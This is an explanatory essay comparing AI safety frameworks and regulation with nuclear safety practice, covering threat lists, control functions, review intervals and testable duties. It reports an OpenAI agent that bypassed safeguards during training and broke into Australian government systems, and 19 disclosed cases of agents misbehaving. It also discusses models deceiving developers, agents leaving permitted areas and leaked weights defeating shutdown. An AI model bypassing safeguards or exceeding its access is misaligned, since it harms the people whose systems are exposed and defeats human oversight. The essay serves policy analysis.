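| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The company | Its own judgement, using five criteria |
| Google's framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research | The company | Its own judgement |

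The treatment of persuasion shows how much it matters who writes the list of threats. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, in an update that split AI safety experts, according to Fortune (2025). The EU Code named harmful manipulation that July, and Google added it to its framework in September. In May 2026, OpenAI gave the subject its own heading in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) says explains how its practices align with the EU Code and the California law. An outside list therefore seems to have led OpenAI to return to a threat it had decided not to track, though the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for its own decisions.

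*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that company frameworks in turn served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This shared basis makes the rules easier to follow, but one omission could appear in all of them, as when 19 French sites used the same flood rule.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear power

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, applies nuclear risk assessment methods to AI. Assessors start with the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and the tools it can use. They trace how each feature could lead to harm, rate the likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then combine the results in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that developers now rely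 too much on selective testing, and that a systematic search would find more routes to harm.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They found that all five fields combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of other risks, and they recommend the same for AI. They acknowledge that firm guarantees are much harder to give for AI, because nobody specifies a model's behaviour by hand the way engineers specify how a valve works.

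Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung are more cautious about relying on risk estimates. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), they conclude that limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

A rough calculation supports their caution. Suppose the risk of an AI-assisted attack is the product of four quantities, such as the number of people who try and the chance that each succeeds. If the high estimate for each quantity is ten times the low one, and the errors are independent, the range for the product spans a factor of about 100. If the same experts made all four estimates and share a bias, the range could span a factor of 10,000. Such an estimate can still show which step in the chain matters most, but it is too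 imprecise to show whether a risk is just above or just below a limit.

Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the early nuclear risk analyses led to thresholds that society accepted, whereas AI companies and AI safety organisations have been setting their own thresholds and replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones. Three of the five rows in the table fit that complaint. Their complaint is a good argument for public decisions about acceptable risk, but not against risk analysis itself.

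None of these four papers addresses whether rules revised after one accident protect against a different one, so applying the nuclear record to AI requirements is an inference.

### An argument from reactors to models

1. AI safeguard requirements follow a list of named threats.
2. Such lists tend to follow the last event.
3. A measure that protects a function also helps against causes that nobody listed.
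4. AI has functions of this kind: stopping or withdrawing a model, limiting access, securing weights and responding to incidents.
5. Requirements should therefore protect those functions directly, as well as addressing the listed threats.

Safeguard requirements mostly follow lists, even where they appear not to. Securing weights is useful against any thief, but developers usually decide how much security a model needs by checking which listed capabilities it has. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model that reaches the top level in a tracked category needs safeguards during development as well as before release. A model that was dangerous in some unlisted way would not trigger this requirement. The storage buildings for portable pumps had the same problem.

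The claim that hazard lists follow the last event is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. To their credit, AI developers listed biological weapons because experts were worried about them, without waiting for an attack. The greater danger is probably that developers copy one another's lists or choose hazards that researchers already know how to measure.

The events at Cruas, Fessenheim and Zaporizhzhia are good evidence that protecting a function guards against unlisted causes of its failure, but none of this evidence comes from AI.

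The argument depends most on whether AI has safety functions like a reactor's. A reactor's three functions come from physics, and if operators maintain them, the public is safe, whatever went wrong. Nobody has shown that any short list of functions would do the same for AI. A model could mislead millions of users even while its weights are secure and its developer can switch it off.

| Function | What it can limit without knowing the threat | What it misses |
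|---|---|---|
| Stopping or withdrawing a model | Harm that requires the model to keep running | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Limiting access | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Misuse by approved users, or harm the model does on its own |
| Securing weights | Theft, whatever the thief wants | Harm through ordinary use |
| Responding to incidents | Further harm from any incident that someone reports | Incidents that nobody detects |

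The right-hand column suggests that the argument is missing a fifth function, detection. At Fukushima, operators who could not read the water level did not know they had to act. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know what its model is doing has no reason to stop it.

Commitments to stop AI development are also less firmly established than they look. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight companies that set conditions for halting development. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The 2026 rewrite made pausing depend partly on what competitors do, whereas a reactor's automatic shutdown doesn't depend on whether other reactors are running. There are commercial reasons for tying a pause to competitors, and perhaps safety reasons too, if pausing would let a less careful competitor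 take the lead.

The nuclear record supports a limited form of the conclusion. Protecting these functions would probably reduce the harm from many unlisted threats. But it would not make an AI system safe the way cooling makes a shut-down reactor safe, and developers would still need lists of threats.

### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's 19 cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model had bypassed safeguards during training. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in mid-September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign that anyone's personal details had leaked.

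The threat was already known, since the EU Code names both cyberattacks and loss of control. The failure was in detection and notification, which makes the case similar to Cruas, where EDF had known for years that debris could block the intake.

The breach also fell far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would probably not have been a reportable incident there either, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This spares developers from reporting trivial events, but it also means they may not have to report near misses. In the nuclear industry, near misses such as diesel generators failing to start led US regulators to take station blackout seriously.

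A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem, because detection took between one and three months. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. If OpenAI had told Australia within 15 days of becoming aware, the notice would have arrived between mid-August and mid-September, about a month earlier at most.

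In late September, Australia told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. This first response was narrow and specific to the event, like raising a sea wall. In a much broader response on 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). They include considering compulsory reports on AI safety, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The review also covered ways to encourage companies to report near misses, such as legal protection for what they disclose.

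The government is considering six duties for AI companies:

- keeping security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identifying and managing serious risks from their models
- notifying the government of incidents rapidly
- allowing independent evaluation
- maintaining and publishing safety and security frameworks
- responding to new standards as the technology changes.

None of these duties is limited to health data or cyberattacks, and four of them concern functions or the search for new threats. The duty to keep controls in place during development would have been relevant in June, whether or not the model had reached a listed level of capability. The government also plans to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties and to have its AI Safety Institute carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown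 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

All of this is still a plan. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, and that the government intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. The bill could lose momentum, as the US task force's proposal for rare events did once the urgent work was under way.

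The Medicare breach was one of many. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. She notes that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing such cases and a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

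These are general revisions, because staff can report a problem whatever its cause. They are also voluntary, so OpenAI can change them at least as freely as US nuclear operators can change their promises about flood protection.

The 19 cases could be more useful than a detailed inquiry into any one of them, because they offer a variety of causes, and such variety seems to have helped US airlines learn. But their number is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how hard OpenAI looks. A developer that has published no such cases may have looked less hard.

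The 2026 cases led to broad proposals and a broad voluntary scheme. The only quick government order among these responses was a narrow one about old computer systems.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

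None of the threat lists appears to single out this possibility. The nearest categories are the EU Code's account of cyberattacks, which mentions automated discovery of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's top cybersecurity level, which concerns models that can break into well-defended systems. Both suggest faults in particular software, which its maker can patch, whereas a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the algorithm, even one written correctly.

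Anthropic's category for automated research comes closer, because it covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security. But its examples in February 2026 were energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, so the frameworks covered the general area without describing the event.

That may have mattered little in practice. The companies could withhold their findings and warn the government without a category for cryptography, much as the crew at Duane Arnold could have used a portable pump after a type of storm the guidance excluded.

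US authorities had already adopted new cryptographic standards because future quantum computers may break the old ones. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, so a protection meant for quantum computers will also help against the flaws the models found. This was partly luck, since the models might have found a flaw in the new standards instead.

The case also shows that switching off a model does not undo a discovery, a limit that has no equivalent for reactors. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third group may well do the same, and withholding the methods probably only delays this. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the new standards to the first half of 2027. Organisations that haven't planned a switch will take longer, and safeguards on a model cannot help them.

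### How long an assumed threat level lasts

Four days earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). It reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing how well models can attack, in every completed run without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

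The test was limited because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team might still stop such an attack. But a model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. Anyone who assumed that spring that models could not break into a hardened network on their own could rely on that assumption for about eight months at most.

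In June, agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months rather than years, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*.

A simple model shows what this means for review dates. Suppose an assumption about attackers lasts $\tau$ months on average and is equally likely to fail in any month. If someone checks and corrects it every $T$ months, the share of time during which it is out of date is

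$$f = 1 - \frac{\tau}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/\tau}\right)$$

With an average life of eight months, the results are as follows.

| Time between reviews | Share of time with an outdated assumption |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 30% |
| 12 months | 48% |
| 10 years | 93% |

The figure of eight months comes from one comparison between two test networks, which is thin evidence, and other threats may change more slowly. Still, a yearly review looks too slow for cyberattacks, and the ten-year cycle used for French reactors would be almost useless. Google has revised its framework every seven to nine months since May 2024, which is fast for a rulebook, but the threat may be changing at least as fast.

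Tying reviews to evidence would be better than tying them to a fixed schedule. The EU Code already does this in part, because a serious incident or near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework early. A regulator could also make results like the institute's a trigger for early reassessment. Developers could borrow cliff-edge testing, assuming ever more capable attackers until a safeguard fails. They would then know how much margin they had before a new model used it up.

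OpenAI's scale has a related problem, because the 2025 framework has no level above "Critical." OpenAI gave both models that rating for cybersecurity, and the institute says its result supports this. The scale can't show how far a model has passed the Critical threshold, just as a river gauge that ends at the design flood can't show how far the water has risen above it.

### Where AI differs from floods

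The most important difference between attackers and floods is that attackers adapt. Suppose a network has ten equally likely ways in, and its owner closes nine. A flood that hits one route at random gets in one-tenth as often. An attacker tries routes until one works, which takes 5.5 attempts on average instead of one. At $200 an attempt, closing nine routes adds about $900 to the cost of the attack.

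That is an argument for protecting functions, since a good plan for shutting out an intruder works however the intruder got in. But unlike a flood, an attacker can deliberately target those functions.

The nuclear industry has separate rules for attackers and natural hazards. US regulators define a "design basis threat", which describes the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. At least every three years, they stage a mock assault at each plant. AI developers do something similar when they hire people to attack their models. These security rules may be a better guide for AI misuse than the flood rules, although the details are mostly secret and so hard for outsiders to judge.

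AI threats also have no return periods, because there are no centuries of records from which to estimate a 1,000-year cyberattack. Regulators can still set requirements by postulating an event without estimating its frequency, as the French did with dam failures. They could assume that someone steals the weights, or that a model's built-in refusals fail, and require AI developers to show what would limit the damage. The UK institute's test with safeguards off works on the same principle. However, this approach gives no guidance on how much money to spend.

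Released weights are a harder problem. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. Once weights are published or stolen, the developer can't stop the model, limit who uses it or see what it is doing. The functions in the argument are therefore not independent. One event can disable all three, just as water in a basement disabled both pumps and their backups. If stopping, access limits and monitoring each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. A 1% chance that the weights leak makes that about 11 times as likely.

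Most of the protection for models with public weights has to come before release or from outside the model, for example from faster software repairs and better cryptography. A compulsory backfit of the Japanese kind wouldn't work, because no owner could carry it out. Supporters of open release point out that open models let far more people study faults and build defences, but this benefit doesn't restore the ability to stop a model.

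### Making broad duties testable

Broad duties can be too vague to enforce. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent their models from causing harm. That phrase leaves as much room for judgement as "reasonably practicable" does in the EU's nuclear safety directive, so a company could satisfy such a duty with a well-written document.

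Functions are easier to specify than threats, however. Just as nuclear regulators asked for coping times in the stress tests, a regulator could ask an AI developer how long it takes to notice that an agent has left its permitted area, to stop every running copy of a model, and to notify the people affected. In the Medicare breach, it took at least a month to notice. No published framework described here has a full set of limits on these times, and the right values are a matter of judgement.

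Drills would show whether the answers are true. A single nuclear plant would need years to run the 59 drills suggested earlier for pump crews, but a developer might stage 59 harmless test incidents for its monitors in a week. The test incidents would still reflect what their designers had thought of, so people from outside the company should design some of them.

Outside checks are thin at present. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several improvements in the company's latest framework but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A plan may fail when an outsider asks to see it work, as one did at Fort Calhoun. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has raised a difficulty with such checks for AI by asking where the government's plan includes people who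 can test models and investigate incidents, and how anyone will know they can do the job.
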